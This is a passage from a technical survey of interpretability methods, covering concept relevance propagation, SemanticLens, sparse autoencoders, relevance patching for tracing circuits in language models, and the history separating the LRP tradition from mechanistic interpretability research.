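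Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both the images chosen by activation and those chosen by relevance. Images chosen by relevance show how the network uses a channel on the available data, but they inherit any error in the propagation rules. They may also miss something that activates the channel strongly but would matter only on new data.

### A test with users

To test whether concept maps help people, Achtibat and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They prepared two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around some images. Each participant saw explanations from one of five methods, with 25 people per method, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

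| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary LRP maps and SHAP scored between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. The people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but performed worst. CRP got the lowest ratings for clarity, probably because it shows much more material.

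The researchers told the participants which artifact to look for, and a black border is easy to recognise. The study therefore shows that concept maps help people confirm a suspicion, which is easier than discovering an unknown shortcut. Even with CRP, the participants wrongly blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no influence.

### Pairs and paths of features

Some explanations need more than one feature at a time. BiLRP, the method that Kauffmann and colleagues applied to X-rays, scores pairs of features, one from each image. Eberle and others introduced it in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). They found clear Clever Hans cases in the similarities that VGG-16 computes. In a digital humanities project, they also used BiLRP to show that a model built for the task was better than VGG-16. BiLRP needs one LRP pass per image for each number in the image's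 representation, so a representation of 512 numbers takes 512 passes. Researchers have since applied it to models that compare texts, according to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

GNN-LRP explains graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In every layer, each node updates its state using its neighbours' states. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake and others, 2020) proposed assigning relevance to walks, which *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) defines as ordered sequences of nodes with one node for each layer, including the input. To compute a walk's relevance, the backward pass follows only that sequence, much as CRP follows only one channel. The relevance of a walk around a ring of atoms could then show that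 the ring matters as a whole, which separate scores for the atoms cannot. A graph with 20 nodes and a network with three layers allow up to $20^4=160{,}000$ walks, and each further layer multiplies this by 20. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) avoids checking them all with algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial time, exactly for paths between neurons and approximately for paths between nodes.

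### SemanticLens

With CRP, a person still has to look at the example images for each channel, and a large network has thousands of channels. SemanticLens hands most of this work to a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns both images and text into vectors and places a photograph of a palm tree close to the words "palm tree". Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe three steps:

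1. For each neuron or channel, collect the images that activate it most (30 were enough on ImageNet) and crop them with CRP to the part that matters.
2. Turn each crop into a vector with the vision-language model and average the vectors. Every neuron now has a position in the same space as words and pictures.
3. Compute with CRP how relevant each neuron is for the predictions of interest.

The first step selects examples by activation, although the group had earlier argued for selecting them by relevance. A neuron's position therefore reflects the inputs that activate it, and only the third step takes into account how the network uses the neuron.

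A user can search the network by typing a word. If $q$ is the vector of the query, $q_0$ that of an empty text and $\vartheta$ that of a neuron, the score is

$$s(q,\vartheta)-s(q_0,\vartheta)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. A neuron with similarities of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.25 to the empty text scores 0.05. Another with 0.28 and 0.15 scores 0.13 and ranks higher, because less of its similarity is generic. To label the neurons, the software gives each one the best-scoring term from a list that the user supplies, or no label if nothing beats the empty text. For an audit, the user lists valid and spurious concepts for a class and checks which of them the relevant neurons match.

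Dreyer and colleagues audited ResNet50v2, a standard ImageNet classifier, in this way. For the class "ox", they found relevant neurons for horns and rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear in the photographs. No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. They found spurious or background concepts among the relevant neurons in all 26 other classes they audited. For example, a neuron for dark-skinned people was relevant for "steel drum".

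They then generated pictures without an ox to test how much the spurious concepts mattered. When a picture showed only one of these concepts, the "ox" score still separated it almost perfectly from real ox pictures (an AUC above 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When the pictures combined palm trees, a cart and an Indian person, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. A spurious neuron can thus be relevant without being enough to cause a mistake by itself.

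The medical example was a VGG-16 model that detects melanoma. Its neurons covered several signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil, but the researchers also found neurons for red skin, band-aids and rulers. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, and accuracy on clean melanoma images rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But adding a red tint still lowered the pruned model's accuracy on other lesions by more than 20%, so the labelled neurons evidently did not account for all of the model's sensitivity to red. Only retraining on altered images reduced that sensitivity strongly.

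The researchers motivate SemanticLens by contrasting neural networks with aeroplanes, whose parts have known functions. Fraunhofer HHI (2025) gives the example of the Airbus A340-600, which has over four million parts whose function and reliability engineers must understand and document. But engineers can test a part against the specification they designed it to meet, whereas a SemanticLens label is a guess about a neuron's function. Another neural network infers the label from a few dozen pictures, and that network may have biases of its own. The audit also finds only what the user has listed, and a person has to inspect the neurons that match nothing.

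### Neurons with several meanings

All this assumes that a channel stands for one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as the VGG-16 channel for vehicles and reptile skin does. A single label for such a neuron is misleading, and a map restricted to it mixes two concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. SemanticLens measures polysemanticity by comparing two groups of a neuron's example images, and its scores agreed fairly well with human judgements (a correlation above 0.74). The measure helps to find polysemantic neurons but does not separate their meanings.

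#### Rotating the layer

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for directions in a layer instead of single neurons. They insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations $a$ with an orthogonal matrix and then rotates them back, so the network's output stays the same. The columns of the matrix form blocks $U_k$, one for each concept. The relevance of concept $k$ is

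$$R_k=(U_k^\top a)^\top(U_k^\top c)$$

where $c$ contains each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. In the small network, the hidden activations are (3, 1) and $c$ is (1, 2). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), these vectors measure 2.6 and 2.2, and the relevance is 5.72. Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), they measure 1.8 and −0.4, and the relevance is −0.72. The two still add up to 5, whereas the neurons themselves had 3 and 2.

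The rotation can therefore be chosen freely, and the researchers use relevance to choose it. Standard methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) pick the directions in which activations vary most, but the network may ignore some of that variation. Principal relevant component analysis finds the one subspace with the most relevance on average. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) finds several, each for a distinct pattern. For VGG-16's "basketball" class, four subspaces gave separate maps for the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball. The user has to choose the layer and the number of subspaces, then name the subspaces.

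#### Splitting a neuron

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split a neuron by where its signal comes from. One neuron in their study responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, presumably through different neurons in the layer below. They took the 100 images that activate a neuron most, attributed its activation on each image to the layer below, and clustered the attributions into two groups, each treated as a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, the software computes the same attribution and assigns the image to the nearer group.

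The example images of the virtual neurons were more alike, as measured by CLIP, than those from clustering the layer's activations. Activations reflect everything in a photograph. For a neuron that detected vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations also varied with aeroplanes and boats elsewhere in the picture. PURE has not yet been tested with people, and it splits a neuron into as many parts as the user asks for, even if the neuron has only one meaning.

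#### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually deal with polysemantic neurons by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions $v_i$:

$$x=\sum_i a_i v_i+b+\varepsilon$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the directions don't capture. There are far more directions than neurons, but only a few are active for any one input. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) connects this technique to theories of how brains encode information.

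The Berlin group adopted the technique in *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025). They trained autoencoders with 30,000 directions on the last block of CLIP's image model and allowed 64 to be active per image. The directions matched 5,363 different concept labels, compared with fewer than 500 for PCA. Part of this gap was inevitable, since PCA cannot produce more directions than the layer has dimensions, roughly a thousand here. Most of the autoencoder directions had surprisingly low clarity, meaning that their example images had little in common. Strongly active directions were clearer (a correlation of 0.75). Relevance grows with activation, so the directions that matter for a prediction tend to be easier to interpret.

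Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues scored each direction by its activation times the gradient of the output. They used the scores to find directions with unexpected influence, and collected over 220 failures. For example, CLIP confuses the two meanings of "crane", the bird and the machine.

In a melanoma classifier built on a medical version of CLIP, one influential direction represented a red background. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. Retraining the classifier with random amounts of this direction added to the data, much as A-ClArC does with an artifact, reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy caused by the red tint from 20.6 points to 5.1.

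They analysed only the last block, where little computation separates a direction from the output and a plain gradient estimates the direction's effect reasonably well. Gradients become less reliable in earlier layers, and researchers who trace circuits through language models have begun to replace them with LRP rules.

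## Tracing circuits in language models with relevance rules

To find a circuit in a language model, researchers need to know how much each component matters for the behaviour they are studying. The most direct test is to change one component and rerun the model, but even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and testing each one separately would take as many runs. Since 2025, several groups have used LRP rules to estimate the results of all these tests from one backward pass.

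### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. A standard task is indirect-object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". The second prompt swaps the names, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the original prompt $x$, overwrites the activation of one component $n$ with its value from the second prompt $x'$, and lets the model compute the rest. If $L$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the component's effect is

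$$c(n)=L\big(x\mid n\leftarrow n(x')\big)-L(x)$$

Researchers average this effect over many pairs of prompts. A strongly negative value means that the component carries information about who receives the drink.

Every component needs its own run. The five main models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have at most 4 billion parameters, but each contains 234 to 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks and 229,376 to 350,208 feed-forward neurons.

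Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of $L$ at the original prompt:

$$\hat c(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial n}$$

Attribution patching takes one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, however many components the model has. Its estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly between the two activations. Nanda found that it fails notably in the residual stream, where activations are large and the normalisation step is far from linear.

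### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in activation and replace the gradient with an LRP coefficient $\rho$, which is a neuron's relevance divided by its activation:

$$\hat c_{\mathrm{RelP}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\rho(n)$$

In relevance patching (RelP), the coefficient is the altered gradient from a backward pass that treats certain factors as constants. The method therefore also needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

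The vector (3, 4), used earlier to show how gradient times input fails under normalisation, also shows what the replacement changes. Suppose two components each write one entry, and the output is the first entry divided by the vector's length, $3/5=0.6$. The gradients with respect to the two entries are 0.128 and −0.096. Treating the length as a constant gives coefficients of 0.2 and 0 instead.

| Change | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
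|---|---|---|---|
| First entry from 3 to −3 | −1.2 | −0.77 | −1.2 |
| Second entry from 4 to −4 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Second entry from 4 to 0 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0 |

Relevance patching is exact in the first two rows because the rule treats the length as constant, and changing a sign leaves it at 5. In the last row the length falls to 3, and only the gradient reflects the effect. Swapping two names in a prompt probably changes the direction of the residual stream much more than its length, so the rule would suit that case.

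Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts built from three sentence templates. They computed the effect of each residual-stream position, attention output and feed-forward output by activation patching, then correlated the two estimates with these effects. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
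|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
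| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

The largest gain was on the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. On attention outputs the gain was mostly small, because attribution patching already reached a correlation of 0.88 or more in six of the eight models, and in GPT-2 Small relevance patching was slightly worse.

The weakest results come from Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Relevance patching still beat attribution patching there, but its correlations were between 0.55 and 0.62. This matters because approximations are most useful in large models. The test also covers only one task. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the size of the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

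In these runs, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used only some of the LRP rules for transformers. They treated the normalisation divisor and each activation function's ratio of output to input as constants, and they halved the relevance at the gates of Qwen2 and Gemma 2. They list the CP-LRP rule that freezes attention weights but did not apply it, so the ordinary gradient still flowed through the softmax. They suggest that choosing the attention rules more carefully could improve the results.

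#### Sending the attribution through queries and keys

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also uses one backward pass but needs no second prompt. It handles attention differently, giving half of each head's attribution to the values and a quarter each to the queries and the keys. It uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax.

Jantsch and colleagues compared relevance scores with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 14 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. They attribute this to the roughly 900 heads that have almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

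They also varied how they split the weight between the content (the values and the ungated half of each feed-forward block) and the parts that control the flow of information. Giving the content 50 to 70% worked best for ranking input words, and about 20% worked best for ranking heads and neurons. The sweep used a single collection of factual sentences, but it suggests that freezing attention weights discards information useful for finding important components.

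The backward pass saves more time on longer texts. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, exact patching took 5,371 seconds and the backward pass took 129. On short factual sentences, they took 15 and 5 seconds.

### From components to features and neurons

A single head or feed-forward block usually takes part in many behaviours, so researchers often trace circuits through smaller units, usually the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, called features. A circuit can also include the autoencoder's error term as a separate component.

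Circuit researchers use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense than the rest of the LRP literature. They keep the circuit $C$ active, replace all other units with their average activations, and compare the result with the full model $M$ and with a model in which every unit has its average value, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{L(C)-L(\varnothing)}{L(M)-L(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 5, the fully averaged model scores 1 and the circuit scores 4, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Completeness is the same fraction when the circuit is averaged out and the rest of the model stays active. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

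Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used relevance patching to find circuits of sparse-autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. The circuits were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely reduced performance, so the autoencoders there did not capture everything the task requires.

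#### Two hundred neurons

The comparison of 100 features with 1,500 neurons seems to favour autoencoders. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the AI research lab Transluce, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. They identify two causes.

One change Arora and colleagues made was to use a feed-forward block's hidden neurons, before the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ mixes them together. Earlier work had used the entries of the block's output, after the mixing. The activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages the model to represent meanings in individual neurons. No such operation acts on the output entries. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

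Arora and colleagues also changed the scoring method, replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching and this time freezing the attention weights as well. They halved the gradient at each gate, as AttnLRP does. Without the halving, a path through ten gated blocks would count 1,024 times. On Llama 3.1 8B, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four agreement templates and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect, and the gap to sparse autoencoders closed. The method needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Relevance patching improved the autoencoder circuits less, and it did not improve those from autoencoders on the residual stream.

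Agreement is a simple task with only two possible answers, and the prompts follow templates, so Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used the scores to pick out 257 neurons, chose 23 of these by hand, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

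The labels come from automatic descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers manually excluded 12 neurons from their circuits. They accept that 257 neurons are still too many for a person to interpret easily.

Relevance patching has less of an advantage for larger components. On a public benchmark for finding circuits among attention heads and feed-forward blocks, its average error was 0.08, the same as attribution patching with ordinary gradients. Relevance patching had a lower error on the harder set of school science questions (0.15 against 0.18) but a higher error on the easier set (0.15 against 0.11). Arora and colleagues call it the best method on this benchmark, which is hard to justify when the two methods have the same average error.

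#### Pruning

Circuit discovery and model compression both require knowing which parts of a network matter. In 2025, Sayed Mohammad Vakilzadeh Hatefi and others, mostly from Fraunhofer HHI, used LRP scores to decide which parts of a language model to prune, or delete. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite this work as showing that the scores support both goals. If pruning preserves only one behaviour, the remaining components are a candidate circuit for it. Relevance patching instead estimates the result of swapping activations between two prompts, so it needs a suitable pair.

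### Comparison with Anthropic's circuit tracing

Anthropic's method also makes a model linear for one prompt and then computes contributions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that replaces the feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, few of them active at once, but it takes the residual stream as input and reconstructs the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. Each feature can contribute to the reconstructed outputs of its own layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

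| Part of the model | Relevance patching, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues | Circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation divisor | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Attention weights | Ordinary gradient | Constant | Constant |
| Activation function | Constant ratio of output to input | Constant ratio of output to input | Replaced by transcoder features |
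| Gated product | Halved | Halved | Replaced by transcoder features |
| Units | Layer outputs or autoencoder features | Hidden neurons | Transcoder features |
| Training beforehand | Only for autoencoders | None | Transcoder |

Circuit tracing uses the same two rules as CP-LRP for normalisation and attention. Ameisen and colleagues take the idea of freezing attention patterns from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework, and build their graphs in essentially the same way as Dunefsky and others did in earlier work on transcoders.

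The similarity extends to the connections between units. In circuit tracing, the weight of the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it, with all nonlinear parts held constant. Suppose a source feature with activation 2 adds to the residual stream with weight 1. An attention weight of 0.5 carries the result to another token, normalisation divides it by 4, and the target feature multiplies it by 3. The connection is then $2\cdot1\cdot0.5\cdot3/4=0.75$, which is half of the target's total input if that total is 1.5.

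This weight has the same form as the numerator $a_iw_{ij}$ in LRP's basic rule, and the weights of a feature's incoming connections add up to its input, just as the contributions to a neuron do. Arora and colleagues then divide the contribution by the target's activation and multiply by the target's own score, which gives the share of the output that flows along the connection. This applies the basic rule between neurons that may be many layers apart.

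LRP and circuit tracing differ mainly in how they treat the feed-forward blocks. LRP keeps the model's own neurons and approximates how each responds. Circuit tracing replaces them with a transcoder, whose units are easier to interpret but reproduce the model imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested this replacement on an 18-layer model, leaving out easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident. With the transcoder alone, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of the cases. To study a given prompt, they add error terms that make the outputs match exactly. Nothing leads into these terms in the graph, so the computation behind them stays unexplained.

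Ameisen and colleagues state that feed-forward neurons could replace transcoder features in their method and still give useful insights. They judge the transcoder worth its high training cost because it makes the circuits simpler and easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues reply that the circuit-tracing paper lacks the most informative comparison, which would replace the features with neurons and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

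As in CP-LRP, freezing attention means that the graph does not show why a head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns. They check their graphs by changing features in the original model, but they keep the attention patterns fixed in these experiments too, so the check cannot detect effects that work through attention.

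### What patching leaves out

Even a perfect approximation to activation patching would share its limits. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two activations, both equal to 4 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 4, so testing one component at a time gives each an effect of zero, even though patching both lowers the output to 0.

The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. Relevance patching and attribution patching both multiply by the change in activation between the two prompts, so a component that does the same thing on both gets a score of zero. In the example about Mary and John, this may include any component that detects that a name should come next. The model needs that computation whichever name is right. Arora and colleagues also score neurons without a second prompt by measuring the change from zero. This avoids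 the problem, but a neuron that is active on every prompt can then get a high score.

Jantsch and colleagues start the backward pass from the logit of the correct word and report that this misses heads that work by suppressing other answers. In the indirect-object task, researchers had already found heads that push against the correct name. Jantsch and colleagues also warn that their approximation discards interactions between components, so it may be inaccurate for circuits whose components strongly depend on one another.

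Finally, the size of an effect doesn't show what a neuron computes. If patching a neuron lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2, the neuron matters, but it may detect a repeated name, a grammatical role or the position of a word. To find out which, researchers have to study the neuron on many inputs and test a specific hypothesis.

### Do the circuits recur?

A description of how a model performs a task should hold for most examples of that task and differ from the description for an unrelated task. Li and Subramani tested both properties on addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of its examples.

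The researchers scored units with relevance patching and with a version of attribution patching that averages gradients along the path between the two prompts. The table shows how much of a typical example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, and how many more percentage points of accuracy a model loses on a task when they remove that task's circuit than when they remove another task's.

| Units | Scoring method | Recurring share | Extra loss on own task |
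|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and blocks recur across examples but are nearly the same for every task. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples, and removing the one for indirect-object identification did not lower accuracy. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, so using them instead did not solve the problem.

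These figures do not directly contradict the 200-neuron circuit for agreement. Ten percent of a model's neurons is more than 20,000, and many may have scores close to zero, where the ranking is unstable. Arora and colleagues averaged scores over sentences in which words at the same position have the same role, which makes recurrence more likely. Still, Li and Subramani found low recurrence at every size they tried, down to 1% of the neurons. A circuit averaged over many examples may therefore describe few of them well.

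The circuits also depended strongly on the scoring method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averaged-gradient circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Anyone who reports a circuit for a behaviour should say which method found it and check whether another method finds the same components.

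### Testing the candidates

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used relevance patching only to generate hypotheses. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, again with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". They used relevance scores to list candidate neurons, added a few found with another method, and then pruned the list by removing neurons one at a time and measuring the effect.

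The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject detect plural nouns, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. The circuit worked almost as well on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb. Yao and colleagues do not regard it as complete, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

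When they scored a neuron, they blocked the backward pass at all other feed-forward blocks, so the score covers only effects that reach the output through attention and the residual stream. This can change how neurons rank. Suppose neuron A adds 2 to the output directly and also switches on a later neuron B, which adds 6. A's total effect is 8, but its score includes only the 2.

| Scoring | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
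|---|---|---|---|
| Later blocks blocked | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Later blocks included | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Effect of removing the neuron | 8 | 6 | |

Excluding the later blocks makes the scores add up to the output but underrates A, whose effect runs mostly through B. Including them makes each neuron's score match the effect of removing it, but counts the 6 twice. In Pythia-1B, the two methods shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons of the final circuit were among the top 35 in both rankings, so the choice did not affect the main result. It would matter more for a behaviour that depends on long chains of feed-forward blocks.

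The circuit also changed during training after the behaviour had settled. Pythia-1B was 99% accurate on agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 95% accurate at the end. It took about 555 neurons at the subject to account for half of the effect at step 2,000, but about 31 at the end. In the same period, the main route for number information moved from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13. A circuit found in one version of a model may therefore be out of date after further training, even if the model's answers are almost the same.

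## Why safety-motivated interpretability grew up apart

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues put LRP coefficients into a patching method in 2025, ten years after LRP was introduced and five years after the term "mechanistic interpretability" entered public use. During those five years, researchers who studied the inside of neural networks to make AI safer mostly built their own tools. The Berlin group treated transformers as a new kind of model to explain and started working on circuits late.

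### Who cited whom

Research on circuits began with an image classifier called InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at the AI company OpenAI, examined its neurons and the weights between them. One of the essay's 44 references has a Berlin connection. It is the paper by Kindermans, Müller and others that introduced PatternAttribution, cited under its original title. The essay cites nothing by Bach, Montavon, Samek or Lapuschkin, but it cites six studies of vision in animals and people.

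In 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers. They reviewed earlier work on attention heads in some detail and credited a related idea to a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. In that review, they mentioned gradient-based attribution only as something their findings could help to test.

A year later Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked at UC Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. None of their 23 references comes from the LRP tradition, but the list includes a forum post, two articles from Anthropic's circuits website and a paper on risks to humanity's survival. Most surprisingly, they don't cite Voita and colleagues, who used LRP in 2019 to rank the attention heads of a transformer, though they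 do cite a different 2019 paper on how many heads a transformer needs.

The two groups also published in different places. *Zoom In* appeared in Distill, an online journal, and the 2021 framework on Anthropic's website. A forum post, *Transformer Circuits*, recommended the framework and a series of explanatory YouTube videos to readers interested in AI safety. The Berlin researchers published in scientific journals and at machine learning conferences and workshops. In February 2022, Ali and colleagues introduced their transformer rules as a way "to bring Explainable AI to Transformers", and linked them to SHAP and integrated gradients through the axiom of conservation. Their introduction shows which field they thought they were addressing, but not what else they had read.

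The two groups did have some links. Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In*, had worked at Google Brain, as had some of Müller's co-authors on the PatternAttribution paper. Some language-model researchers, such as Voita and colleagues, had also used LRP. Three reference lists are a small sample too, and a proper count of citations could give a different result. But many later researchers started from those three papers, and someone who followed their references would have had little chance of finding LRP.

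### Different questions

The simplest explanation is that the two groups wanted to know different things. Olah and colleagues wrote that most interpretability work sought "simple explanations of an entire neural network's behavior", and they proposed instead to spend thousands of hours tracing single neurons and their connections.

Olah and colleagues wanted to work out the procedure a network follows, as their study of curve detectors shows. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that each respond to curves in one orientation, and each takes its input mainly from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between two detectors of similar orientation are positive along the arc of the curve, and the weights between detectors of opposite orientation are negative. The researchers could read the procedure for detecting curves off these weights. They then set all the weights by hand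 to rebuild it, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

For a photograph of a wheel, LRP would divide the "wheel" score among the active curve detectors, but it wouldn't show how any of them recognises a curve. The weights, which are the same for every image, do show that, but not which detectors contributed to the score for this one.

Researchers on both sides described the difference early. Montavon and colleagues set aside "mechanistic or algorithmic understanding" in 2017, three years before *Zoom In*. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their work differed from earlier studies of attention mainly in its goals, because they wanted an end-to-end account of the mechanism.

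The sentence from *Zoom In* fits LRP badly, however, because LRP explains one output, not a network's entire behaviour. The questions also overlapped more once circuit research moved to language models. Wang and colleagues began with an attribution question: which attention heads directly affect the logits? They answered it by replacing a head's activation along its direct path to the output. Then they looked for the heads that influenced the first group, working backwards through the network as LRP does. They also tested what each head does, which LRP does not do. They found, for example, that three heads copy whatever name they attend to, with a success rate above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

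The groups also differed in what they counted as evidence. Olah and colleagues described two common standards, benchmarks and user studies, but preferred a third, taken from natural science. Under this standard, researchers should be able to use a claim about a circuit to predict what happens when they edit the weights. The Berlin group's tests, which used perturbation curves and images with known answers, belong to the benchmark tradition.

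### Different dangers

According to BIFOLD, Samek said LRP was meant to make "individual model decisions transparent and understandable" to doctors, engineers and others who have to rely on a prediction. LRP became known for revealing a classifier that based its decisions on a copyright tag.

Many circuit researchers were worried about a different failure. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that many newcomers came from outside machine learning, often drawn by the argument that language models threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them better could reduce the threat. Wang and colleagues open with the claim that interpretability may be critical for deploying advanced systems safely. Arora and colleagues hope that circuits will expose reasoning steps that a model does not put into words, which would help people oversee it.

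This explains who joined the field after 2021 better than it explains how the field began. *Zoom In* compares its approach to the microscope and the discovery of cells, and presents the study of circuits as a new natural science. It does not mention deceptive machines.

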